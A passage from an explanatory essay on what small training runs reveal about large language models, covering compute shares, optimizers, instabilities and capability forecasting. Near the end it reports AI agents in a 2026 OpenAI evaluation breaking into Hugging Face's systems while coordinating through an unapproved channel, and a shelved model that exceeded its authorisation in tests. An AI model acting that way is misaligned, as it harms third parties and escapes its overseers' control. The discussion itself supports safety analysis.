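4nd / (24d² + 4nd) = n / (6d + n)

| Width d | Context length n | Length-dependent part of attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2,048 | 31% | 46% |
| 12,288 | 2,048 | 2.7% | 65% |
| 12,288 | 131,072 | 64% | 24% |

The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768, and the largest GPT-3 has a width of 12,288. Suppose a student measures the small model, sees that nearly a third of its operations depend on context length, and spends a term finding a way to halve that part. This saves about 15% of the operations in the small model but only 1.4% in the large one. A more efficient MLP would have helped the large model much more.

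A researcher who concluded from GPT-3 that the length-dependent part never matters would also be wrong, because at 131,072 tokens it accounts for most of the computation. According to the formula, it exceeds the rest of the layer's computation once n passes 6d, which is 73,728 tokens for GPT-3's width. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, puts the crossing point at 8d because it assumes an MLP with three matrices, as in many newer models.

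The output step can mislead a student in the same way. *Study Notes*, written by someone working through CS336, calculates the share of a model's computation used to turn the last layer's output into scores for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. With a context of 1,024 tokens, that share is 27.1% in the smallest GPT-2 and 4.7% in the largest. Shrinking the vocabulary therefore looks much more useful in the small model than it would be in a large one.

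Summify's *Stanford CS336 Language Modeling from Scratch*, a machine-made summary of the 2026 lecture, makes the same point with the MLP. It says the MLP's share rises from 44% in small models to 80% at 175 billion parameters. The share does rise with model size, but it cannot reach 80% in the standard layer described here, where it never exceeds 16/24, or two-thirds.

The formula counts every token as attending to the whole context. In a language model, each token attends only to earlier ones, so a program that skips the unnecessary comparisons does about half of the length-dependent work. The operation count also doesn't determine running time, because a GPU often sits idle while data arrives from memory. FlashAttention is fast mainly because it moves less data, so counting operations alone would not have revealed its value.

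The formula is mechanics and holds for both models. The student went wrong by measuring one model and assuming the percentage would stay the same.

### What a university machine can train

Some academics can pretrain more than a minimal model. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), the survey in which a typical academic had about four GPUs, found that 17% of its 50 respondents pretrained models, all with fewer than a billion parameters. Between 70 and 80% used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running finished models and training small ones. Most said they would run experiments that needed more compute if they had the hardware.

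The team then estimated how long such machines would take to repeat the training of well-known models. For each combination of model and hardware, it timed a few training steps on random data and extrapolated to the full run. EleutherAI had trained the billion-parameter Pythia-1B on 64 GPUs for three days. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four A100s would need 18 days.

| Machine | Approximate price in 2024 | Days to train Pythia-1B |
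|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090 (a consumer card) | $4,000 | 109 |
| 8 RTX 3090 | $21,000 | 30 |
| 4 A100 | $85,000 | 18 |
| 4 H100 | $130,000 | 8 |
| 8 H100 | $250,000 | 4 |

These times assume the best settings. With ordinary ones, the four A100s would need 41 days. Some settings save memory by storing less and recalculating or moving more. This should slow training, but the saved memory sometimes allows larger batches, which make training faster overall. A typical combination of these methods took more than twice as long as the best one, and longer than using none of them. Training took about six times as long as calculations from the GPUs' advertised speeds predicted.

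Engineers usually choose such settings by hand, from experience. Khandelwal and colleagues wrote a program that tries the combinations on the researcher's own machine, usually within a few hours, so a group without this particular skill can still find suitable settings. But they mention an "expertise gap" in larger-scale training, which their program only partly covers.

They also explain what the field loses when academics stay out of pretraining. People thought CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images and text, succeeded because of its contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with its own caption. About two years later, controlled experiments showed that the loss mattered less than people had thought, though Khandelwal and colleagues put the delay at three years. A researcher with only the finished model could not have run those experiments, because they required training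 similar models with a different loss.

Much larger models are hard to train on a machine that can train Pythia-1B in a week or two. Training Pythia-6.9B would take 77 days on eight A100s, and a comparison needs at least two runs. Academics with good hardware can therefore run controlled pretraining experiments at around a billion parameters, while many others are limited to a few hundred million.

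Researchers can rent GPUs instead of buying them. Repeating the training of Pythia-1B on four H100s takes about 768 GPU-hours in total, which would have cost roughly $1,500 to $2,500 at the hourly prices that Stanford (2025) listed for people following CS336 at home. In March 2026 the course listed NVIDIA's newer B200 at $4.99 to $7.49 an hour. The B200 is somewhat more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a dollar bought about as much computation as it had at the earlier H100 prices.

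Better recipes have lowered the price of a small model more. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that does everything from training the tokenizer to running a chat page. Its basic model has about 560 million parameters and learns from 11.2 billion tokens. Using the rule of six operations per parameter and token, this takes

6 × 0.56 × 10⁹ × 11.2 × 10⁹ ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

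or about four hours and $100 on eight rented H100s. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about 500,000 times as much. Karpathy compared a conversation with the $100 model to one with a kindergartener.

By early 2026 Karpathy and other contributors had cut the time needed to train a model as capable as the largest GPT-2 to about two hours, at a cost of around $48. He estimates that training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. A nanochat user mainly sets the number of layers, and the program calculates the width, learning rate and length of training from it. This makes it easy to train a series of increasingly large models and check whether an improvement still helps at each size.

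### How often a small run picks the better data

Companies also train small models to choose between datasets, because they cannot afford a full run on each. *DataDecide* (2025), by Ian Magnusson and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, measured how often this works. The team prepared 25 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. On each, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to a billion parameters, and repeated the runs with different random seeds.

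Any two of the 25 datasets form a pair, so there are 300 pairs. For each pair, the team asked whether the dataset that gave the better small model also gave the better one at a billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters picked the winner about 80% of the time. Guessing would get half right, so this beats an obvious guess by a wide margin, and it is cheap. The number of training tokens rises in proportion to the model's size, so the smaller run takes about

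0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 2%

of the compute. Still, about 60 of the 300 choices would be wrong, and a team that settled ten such questions this way should expect about two mistakes. Presumably many of the mistakes involve datasets that are almost equally good, where a wrong choice costs little.

The team also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes. For the same compute, none predicted the winner better than ranking the datasets at a single small size. The choice of measure mattered more than the choice of fitting method. Small models often do no better than chance on a multiple-choice test, so their scores contain almost no information. But a model that chooses the wrong answer may still give the right one a slightly higher probability after training on better data. With measures based on these probabilities, the team could predict the winner on several tests more than 80% of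 the time from tiny runs that used only 0.01% of the compute.

All of this concerns the step up to a billion parameters, and the leading models are hundreds of times larger or more. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a practitioner trying to put tacit knowledge about training into words, gives a reason to expect trouble carrying results over to larger models. According to the essay, models learn common patterns first, and learning rarer ones takes a larger model or longer training. A small model trained mostly on web pages will learn forum slang and celebrity gossip long before any difficult mathematics, but the same model could learn that mathematics if the dataset contained more of it.

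A small run can therefore show which dataset teaches a skill early, but a developer of a large model needs to know which dataset keeps improving that skill. According to the essay, getting better at predicting web text helps with mathematics while models are weak but much less once they are strong. The essay gives no measurements for this and describes itself as partly "vibes". Researchers could use the *DataDecide* models, which the Allen Institute has released, to check whether the wrongly ranked pairs of datasets are those in which one dataset has more material that only larger models can learn.

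### Making a small model fail like a large one

People who train small models can study some failures that seem to occur only in large ones. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, produced two such failures in small models by using learning rates much higher than anyone would normally choose.

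In one of these failures, attention scores grow, a problem QK-Norm later solved in Marin's 32-billion-parameter run. In the other, the model's output scores drift far from the logarithms of the token probabilities calculated from them. Small models showed both failures at high learning rates, and the remedies that had worked in large models also worked in small ones. The remedy for the second failure adds a small penalty to the loss, 10⁻⁴ · (log Z)², where Z is the sum the model divides by to turn scores into probabilities.

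To compare models, the team measured how much a badly chosen learning rate hurts. For each learning rate η in a wide range, it recorded the final loss L(η) and calculated the average of

min(L(η), L₀) − L*

where L₀ is the loss before training and L* is the best loss at any of the learning rates. A model that reaches nearly the same loss everywhere scores close to zero. A model that diverges at half the learning rates scores much higher, though the limit L₀ keeps one spectacular failure from dominating the average. Without QK-Norm, this sensitivity increased as models grew, so a learning rate that was safe for a small model could ruin a larger one.

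The team also measured how the largest attention scores grew with model size and learning rate, and extended the trend to predict that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would become unstable at a learning rate of 0.01. It then trained that model, which became unstable as predicted.

A second trend concerned a constant in the AdamW optimizer, which in simplified form changes each weight in proportion to

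m / (√v + ε)

where m is a running average of the weight's gradients and v a running average of their squares. The constant ε prevents division by zero and is usually 10⁻⁸, far too small to matter in a small model. But gradients shrink as models grow. If a typical gradient is also around 10⁻⁸, then √v is about as large as ε and the update is only about half its intended size. The team noticed the trend before it caused trouble, and lowering ε improved the larger model.

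Small models were useful here because the team tracked internal quantities that change with model size. The final loss alone would not have revealed a problem. But the team knew which quantities to track mainly because people training large models had already run into these failures and reported them. Someone who had trained only small models in 2020 would have had no particular reason to watch the attention scores.

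Marin's team had left out QK-Norm because its earlier models were stable without it. Training a small version at several learning rates that were too high might have shown how close the design was to failing. Nobody has reported trying this with Marin's exact settings, so this is a guess.

### An optimizer from a speed contest

The Muon optimizer is probably the best recent example of an idea developed on very small models and then used to train a very large one. Keller Jordan and others introduced it in late 2024 in a contest based on Karpathy's earlier code. Contestants try to train a model about the size of GPT-2 Small to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The starting program took 45 minutes, and by early 2025 the record was about three minutes.

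Jordan thought such a contest was also a good way to compare optimizers. Researchers who propose a new optimizer often compare it with a carelessly tuned version of the standard one and report an improvement that others can't reproduce. In a contest, rivals have a reason to tune the standard optimizer well, and a new record counts only if the program runs faster.

Muon works on whole matrices of weights. For each matrix it keeps M, a running total of recent gradients, which mathematicians can write as

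M = UΣVᵀ

Here U and V describe independent directions in which the matrix could change, and Σ says how strongly the gradients push in each. Often a few directions dominate. Muon replaces M with UVᵀ, so every direction gets the same strength. If the strengths were 10 and 0.1, both become 1, and the model also learns from the weak direction, which an ordinary update would almost ignore. Calculating U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon first scales M down to get a matrix X and then repeats the following step five times:

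X ← 3.4445·X − 4.775·(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315·(XXᵀ)²X

This brings the strengths roughly to 1 using only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly.

When Jordan described Muon in December 2024, he listed as an open question whether it would work for models with more than 20 billion parameters, trained on over a trillion tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot AI partly answered this in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). In longer runs, the weights kept growing until the original version lost its advantage. Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and adjusted the size of the update to the shape of each matrix. It reported that, with these changes, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss.

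The next problem appeared while Moonshot was developing Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), when Moonshot used Muon to train a medium-sized model, which had 53 billion parameters and used 9 billion per token, attention scores soon rose above 1,000. This happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. Moonshot could not use QK-Norm because K2 has a compressed form of attention that never calculates the full keys when the model is running.

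Moonshot's engineers developed a different remedy, QK-Clip. After each update, they check the largest score S in each attention head (one of the parallel units that make up attention). If S exceeds a limit τ = 100, they multiply the matrices that produce the queries and the keys by

√(τ / S)

For a score of 400, the factor is √0.25 = 0.5. Halving both matrices divides their product by four and brings the score back to 100. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens this way and reports no loss spikes. Scores often reached the limit during roughly the first third of training, and later stayed below it without rescaling.

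Muon's basic idea therefore carried over from a contest that anyone with a rented machine could enter, but the contest results did not show that attention scores would explode. Small models were useful again once the engineers had a remedy, QK-Clip. They tested it on a small model, with its limit set much lower so that it would act often, and found that it hardly affected the loss.

The size of Muon's advantage is less certain than the advantage itself. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen, David Hall, Tengyu Ma and Percy Liang tuned each optimizer carefully before comparing them. Methods of Muon's type were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Moonshot's twofold saving is hard to reconcile with this, though differences in how well each team tuned AdamW may explain some of the gap.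 Either way, it was risky to expect the contest's advantage to continue unchanged, and much safer to predict only that Muon would be somewhat better.

### When agents run the small experiments

In March 2026 Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that has an AI agent do the trial and error. The agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and measures its loss on text not used in training. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. It can run about 12 experiments an hour, or around a hundred overnight. The human mainly writes the instructions, in plain English.

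Karpathy also let an agent tune nanochat for about two days. It tried roughly 700 changes on a 12-layer model and found about 20 that lowered the loss. He then applied these to a 24-layer model, where they also helped, reducing the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. One change added a scaling factor that he had overlooked in his version of QK-Norm, and without which attention was spread too thinly over the tokens.

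When an agent tries 700 changes, some will lower the loss by luck, and it will keep those too. Testing the changes on the larger model is a good safeguard, since a lucky change should not help there. But going from 12 to 24 layers is a much smaller increase in scale than going from Muon's contest to Kimi K2, and Karpathy has reported only one such exercise. The agent was also improving code that an expert had already written and optimizing a metric that he had chosen.

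Karpathy had done this kind of tuning by hand for about two decades, and that experience presumably helped him decide which of the agent's results to believe. A student who leaves the tuning to an agent from the beginning gets the better model without making the mistakes. Liang and Hashimoto have noticed a milder form of this in CS336. They let students ask a chatbot about concepts or low-level programming, but ask them to turn off AI autocomplete because they have found that it makes engaging deeply with the material much harder. They give no figures, and their warning also appeared in the 2025 edition of the course, so it predates autoresearch.

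The same thing could happen inside the companies that train frontier models. Their engineers also develop judgement by choosing small experiments and seeing the results. If agents take over this work, the engineers will still decide what to measure and which findings to risk using in a large run, but will have seen fewer of their own guesses fail. They would know their experiments mainly from a log, much as outsiders know Marin's. They would still have the advantage of seeing the large runs, where failures such as K2's exploding scores first appear.

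Agents could also give people more practice, if they guess the results first. A student could read each change the agent made overnight, write down a guess about whether it lowered the loss, and only then look at the result. A hundred experiments would give the student a hundred guesses to check, more than most people could get in months of training models by hand, though all would be about models that train in five minutes.

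## Forecasting frontier systems from the outside

Companies train small models partly to estimate how good a large one will be before they pay to train it. Outsiders cannot do this for a company's next model because they don't know its training recipe, so they look for trends in the models that companies have already released. Both groups can predict average test scores fairly well, but they are still surprised by results on individual tasks. Predicting how a new model will behave when it works on its own seems even harder.

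### How OpenAI forecast GPT-4

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company had trained smaller models by the same methods, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It then fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

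where C is compute, b is a negative number, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute one used. Suppose, to invent a value, that b is −0.1. Ten thousand times as much compute then leaves about 40% of the removable loss. If the engineers had measured b as −0.12, they would have predicted 33%. A small error in the slope matters a great deal over such a distance, but OpenAI's forecast was very close.

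A loss says little about whether a model can write a working program. OpenAI therefore also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, with the formula

−average of log(pass rate) = α · C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work, and α and k are positive constants. If the left side falls from 2 to 1, the typical pass rate rises from about 14% to 37%. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how difficult smaller models found them, and registered its predictions before training finished. GPT-4 did roughly as well as predicted on five of the groups but worse than predicted on the easiest one. The report includes a graph for only one group, so outsiders have to take the accuracy of the others largely on trust.

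The report also describes a task where extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. The task, called Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking. An 80% chance of winning $100 with a 20% chance of losing $50 is a good bet, worth $70 on average, even if the gambler happens to lose. In the prompt's worked examples, people always win their good bets and lose their bad ones, so looking only at the outcome also gives the right answers. The real question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites this task as a case of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI had access to all the smaller models, yet it listed this among the capabilities that "remain hard to predict".

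Forecasts like those for loss and HumanEval need a controlled family of models that differ in size and length of training but share the same kind of data, architecture and training method. Otherwise the curve mixes the effect of compute with the effects of other differences. If one of the small models had been trained on cleaner data, its loss would have fallen below the curve and tilted the fit, and the error would have grown as the curve was extrapolated to GPT-4.

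*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a public version of this method from the Allen Institute for AI. It uses a "ladder" of small models to predict a larger model's loss on a task, and then its score from that loss. Outsiders can build such a ladder for a model with a public recipe, such as OLMo, but could not have built one for GPT-4 because OpenAI did not disclose its size, training data, compute or training method. Even published scaling laws are often hard to check. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that most left out details a reader would need to reproduce the result.

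### A scaling law from other people's models

Outsiders do have a large number of finished models, though these come from many different recipes. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* plotted 36 of them against their training compute and found that average scores on two large collections of tests roughly followed an S-shaped curve. However, models with the same compute can differ enormously. EleutherAI's largest Pythia model and Microsoft's phi-2 both took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP to train, but Pythia scored 26% on MMLU, hardly better than guessing, and phi-2 scored 58%. (The comparison flatters phi-2 somewhat, because it leaves out the compute used to generate some of its training data.)

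Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to use such different models together without training any. Hashimoto also co-teaches Stanford's CS336. The method has four steps:

1. Collect public scores. The team used 77 base models from 21 families, such as Llama 2 and Pythia, and eight common benchmarks.
2. Reduce each model's scores to a few numbers. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combinations of scores along which models differ most, S = γB, where B is the list of scores and γ the weights. Three such numbers accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80%. The second mostly reflected mathematics and coding, and the third programming.
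3. Relate these capabilities to compute within each family f, using S = θ_f · log C + ν_f. The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how efficiently that family turns compute into capability, so Pythia and phi-2 no longer have to lie on the same line.
4. Relate the capabilities to success at some harder task with an S-shaped curve, accuracy = σ(β · S + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The last step assumes that general capability predicts success at the task in the same way in every model family. If it does, a researcher can fit one curve to dozens of models instead of the three to five usually available in a single family.

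To make the results easier to read, the team expressed each model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would have needed to match it. Its published formulas for the GSM8K word problems are

without written reasoning: accuracy = σ(1.09 · log₁₀ C − 4.77)

with written reasoning: accuracy = σ(2.04 · log₁₀ C − 5.53)

where C is this equivalent compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. They give the following predictions.

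| Equivalent compute | About as capable as | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | Llama 2 7B | 6% | 17% |
| 840 | Llama 2 70B | 17% | 61% |
| 8,400 | A Llama 2 model with ten times the compute of the 70B | 38% | 92% |

Users of the GPT-3 API noticed that step-by-step prompting helped small models only a little. If researchers plot its effect on enough small models, they can predict how much more it will help large ones.

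### What the held-out models showed

Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks included several that other researchers had called "emergent" because scores stay near chance as models grow and then seem to jump. The new curves predicted where the jump would come, even when almost none of the smaller models could do the task. Curves based on compute alone did much worse. A smooth but steep rise looks like a jump when there are only five models across a huge range of sizes.

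The team already knew the scores of the 30 larger models when it designed the method. As a stricter test, it published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 models released since then, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were reasonably accurate, though those for GSM8K without written reasoning were somewhat off.

Ruan and colleagues also used weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row to complete a task. The prediction was accurate even though nobody outside OpenAI knew GPT-4's compute. However, it relied on GPT-4's published scores on ordinary benchmarks, so it showed that the team could predict how an existing model would do on an unfamiliar test, not how a future model would perform. The forecasts were also too low when the team fitted the curve to fewer of the strong agents.

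To forecast an unreleased model's performance from compute, an outsider would need to know how much compute the company was using and how efficient its new recipe was. The company can measure both on small runs. The method also cannot determine which data a developer should use in pretraining, and the paper describing it says it does not replace controlled experiments for such decisions.

### Later tests and criticism

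Scores on some tasks do not follow any simple curve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that tried to predict scores from pretraining loss. Only 18 of them, or 39%, improved smoothly as the loss fell. On the others, scores fell, went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. Small details also mattered. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down in one set of experiments but rose smoothly for the *DataDecide* models, which were tested with a different number of answer choices.

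This criticism applies at least as much to insiders, since the results on the 46 tasks came from controlled families of models with known losses. Knowing a model's loss curve therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast of its performance on a particular task. Lourie and colleagues add that better techniques may eventually make such predictions more reliable, much as training neural networks became routine after years of difficulty. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that different skills grow in different ways across tests and model families, so one general law describes them poorly.

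A forecast can also fail because developers find better methods. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. They estimated how high a model could score after all later training, given its pretraining compute, by drawing a curve that 98% of models should fall below. They then tested whether the curve still held for models released over the next few months.

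Last year's curve predicted newer models' scores to within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks, and its forecasts for general knowledge were about right. Its forecasts for difficult mathematics were too low, probably because developers were improving their models' post-training.

The comparison covered only amounts of compute that both older and newer models had used, so it shows that the curve is stable over time, but not that it extends to larger models. The curve also did only modestly better than a simple ceiling that ignored compute. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for the ceiling.

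### Using the calendar instead of compute

Companies rarely publish the compute of their best models, but everybody knows when those models came out. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, therefore tried to predict scores from release dates. They first fitted a straight line from date to general capability,

z = c · date + d

and then an S-shaped curve from general capability to the score on a particular test,

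score = σ(e · z + f)

They tried both Ruan's first component and Chatbot Arena Elo ratings as z. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They fitted the curves to older models and predicted newer ones, using 38 models in all. For the best models of each period, the typical error was about 8 percentage points with Ruan's component and 9.5 with Elo. Predicting the score directly from compute gave an error of about 12 points.

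The date predicts better than compute because it reflects both compute and training methods, which improved steadily over the years in the sample. The date itself causes nothing, so the forecast depends on that steady improvement continuing. It would miss a sudden slowdown or the arrival of a new technique. The team said that its forecasts left out one technique that had just appeared, letting models reason for longer before answering.

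The team used the Elo version to forecast the best scores in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real software. The forecast was 54% for a simple agent and 87% for one that experts had carefully tuned. The difference comes from elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the team's simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one. Outsiders who test a model with a basic setup may therefore badly underestimate what its owner, or a determined customer, can get it to do.

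Even if agents went on to reach the forecast scores, they might not have the ability that the forecaster had in mind. OpenAI's February 2026 audit of this benchmark, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, found that at least 82 of the 500 problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. An agent scoring 87% fails only 65 problems, so it must pass at least 17 of the faulty ones. It might do so by luck, or because it had seen the problems in training, as the audit found some leading models had.

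### Two yardsticks built outside the companies

Because individual benchmarks become less useful over time, some organisations measure progress in other ways. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives estimates of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5.

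A forecaster who extends this trend must choose a start date for it. METR's table gave a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Over a year, the shorter doubling time implies a 17-fold increase and the longer one less than a fourfold increase.

METR can also no longer reliably measure the strongest models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached 16 hours. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

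The other measure is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark scale used in *Frontier Lag*. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, found that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025, so an outsider could have extended that trend by thirteen months and forecast a score of about 166. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167.

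This is impressive for so simple a method, although it is easy to find a line that fits when one already knows the answer. A more basic limit is that two models with the same index score can be good at different things, so one cannot tell from a score of 167 whether a model can run a laboratory experiment or will delete a user's files.

### How the experts have done

People can also forecast from general knowledge and judgement, which is closer to what this field means by intuition. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month. Some of these forecasts will take years to check. For instance, the median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of working hours in the United States by 2030.

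Benchmark forecasts can be checked sooner, and the experts' forecasts have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which covers the same panel, reports that recent results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In 2026, extrapolating past trends may therefore have predicted benchmark scores better than a typical specialist did.

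The median of such a mixed panel cannot show whether people inside the companies were less surprised than the rest, and neither could the survey on emergent misalignment. That comparison would require scoring the same forecasts separately for each group. "Industry" is also too broad a category for this comparison, because most people who work on AI in industry have never trained a frontier model.

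*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates employees of AI companies from academic economists, policy researchers, the general public and forecasters with a record of accuracy. It compares what these groups believe about the American economy, so it cannot yet show which group is right. Even if it could, the result would be weak evidence about what people learn by training models, because someone can understand loss curves very well and have no idea how quickly hospitals will buy software.

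In a fair test, insiders and outsiders would predict the same model's scores before its training began. Insiders might still do better only because they knew the size of the training run and the results of smaller ones. To find out whether experience of training matters in itself, the organisers would have to give outsiders the same information. OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before large training runs started, and hoped this would become common. If companies published such predictions in advance, anyone could make competing predictions for the same models.

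### Capability and conduct

All these forecasts concern capability, meaning what a model can do when asked. They don't predict its conduct when it has some freedom. A model that can break into a computer will not necessarily do so. Most scaling laws average over many test questions, and such averages tend to change smoothly. But serious misconduct may be rare and may depend on circumstances that no tester thought to set up.

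Suppose an agent does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs. A developer who tests it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A million runs by customers would produce around 100 incidents. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which isn't true when agents can communicate with one another.

In July 2026, agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and a separate investigation by METR, both published in August, describe how hundreds of agents took part and coordinated through a channel that nobody had approved. Four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

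OpenAI had trained the models, chosen the test and run the machines, but the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. Some people at the company may have worried that something like this could happen one day, but such a worry is too general to count as a forecast. The episode suggests that developers may have little warning of what many copies of a model will do together, even when they know how it was trained and have its capability scores.

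It does not show that outsiders would have done better. METR's investigators explained the agents' behaviour afterward, using material that OpenAI had to provide. Nobody seems to have asked insiders and outsiders to predict what the agents would do.

### Seeing the next model first

Insiders can reply that they can test the next model months before anybody else hears of it, so they don't need to predict it from the current one. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Outsiders learned of the problem from the news and could not try the model.

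This is a real advantage in observation, and for safety it may matter more than skill at forecasting. But OpenAI had evidently expected to release the model and changed its plans when it saw the results, so its staff had not foreseen the failure with much confidence either. They found out sooner that they were wrong, and presumably learned something that will improve their next guess.

When a company shelves a model, outsiders' forecasts can be biased as well as delayed, because they fit their trends to released models, which have passed the company's own tests. Suppose a company trains ten models in a year, three of them regularly exceed their authority, and it releases only the other seven. An outsider who tests all seven carefully may conclude that the company's methods rarely produce this fault, though three of the ten models had it. More testing of the released models will not correct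 the estimate. Outsiders would need to know about the three unreleased models, either from the company's own reports or from the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed in their companies.
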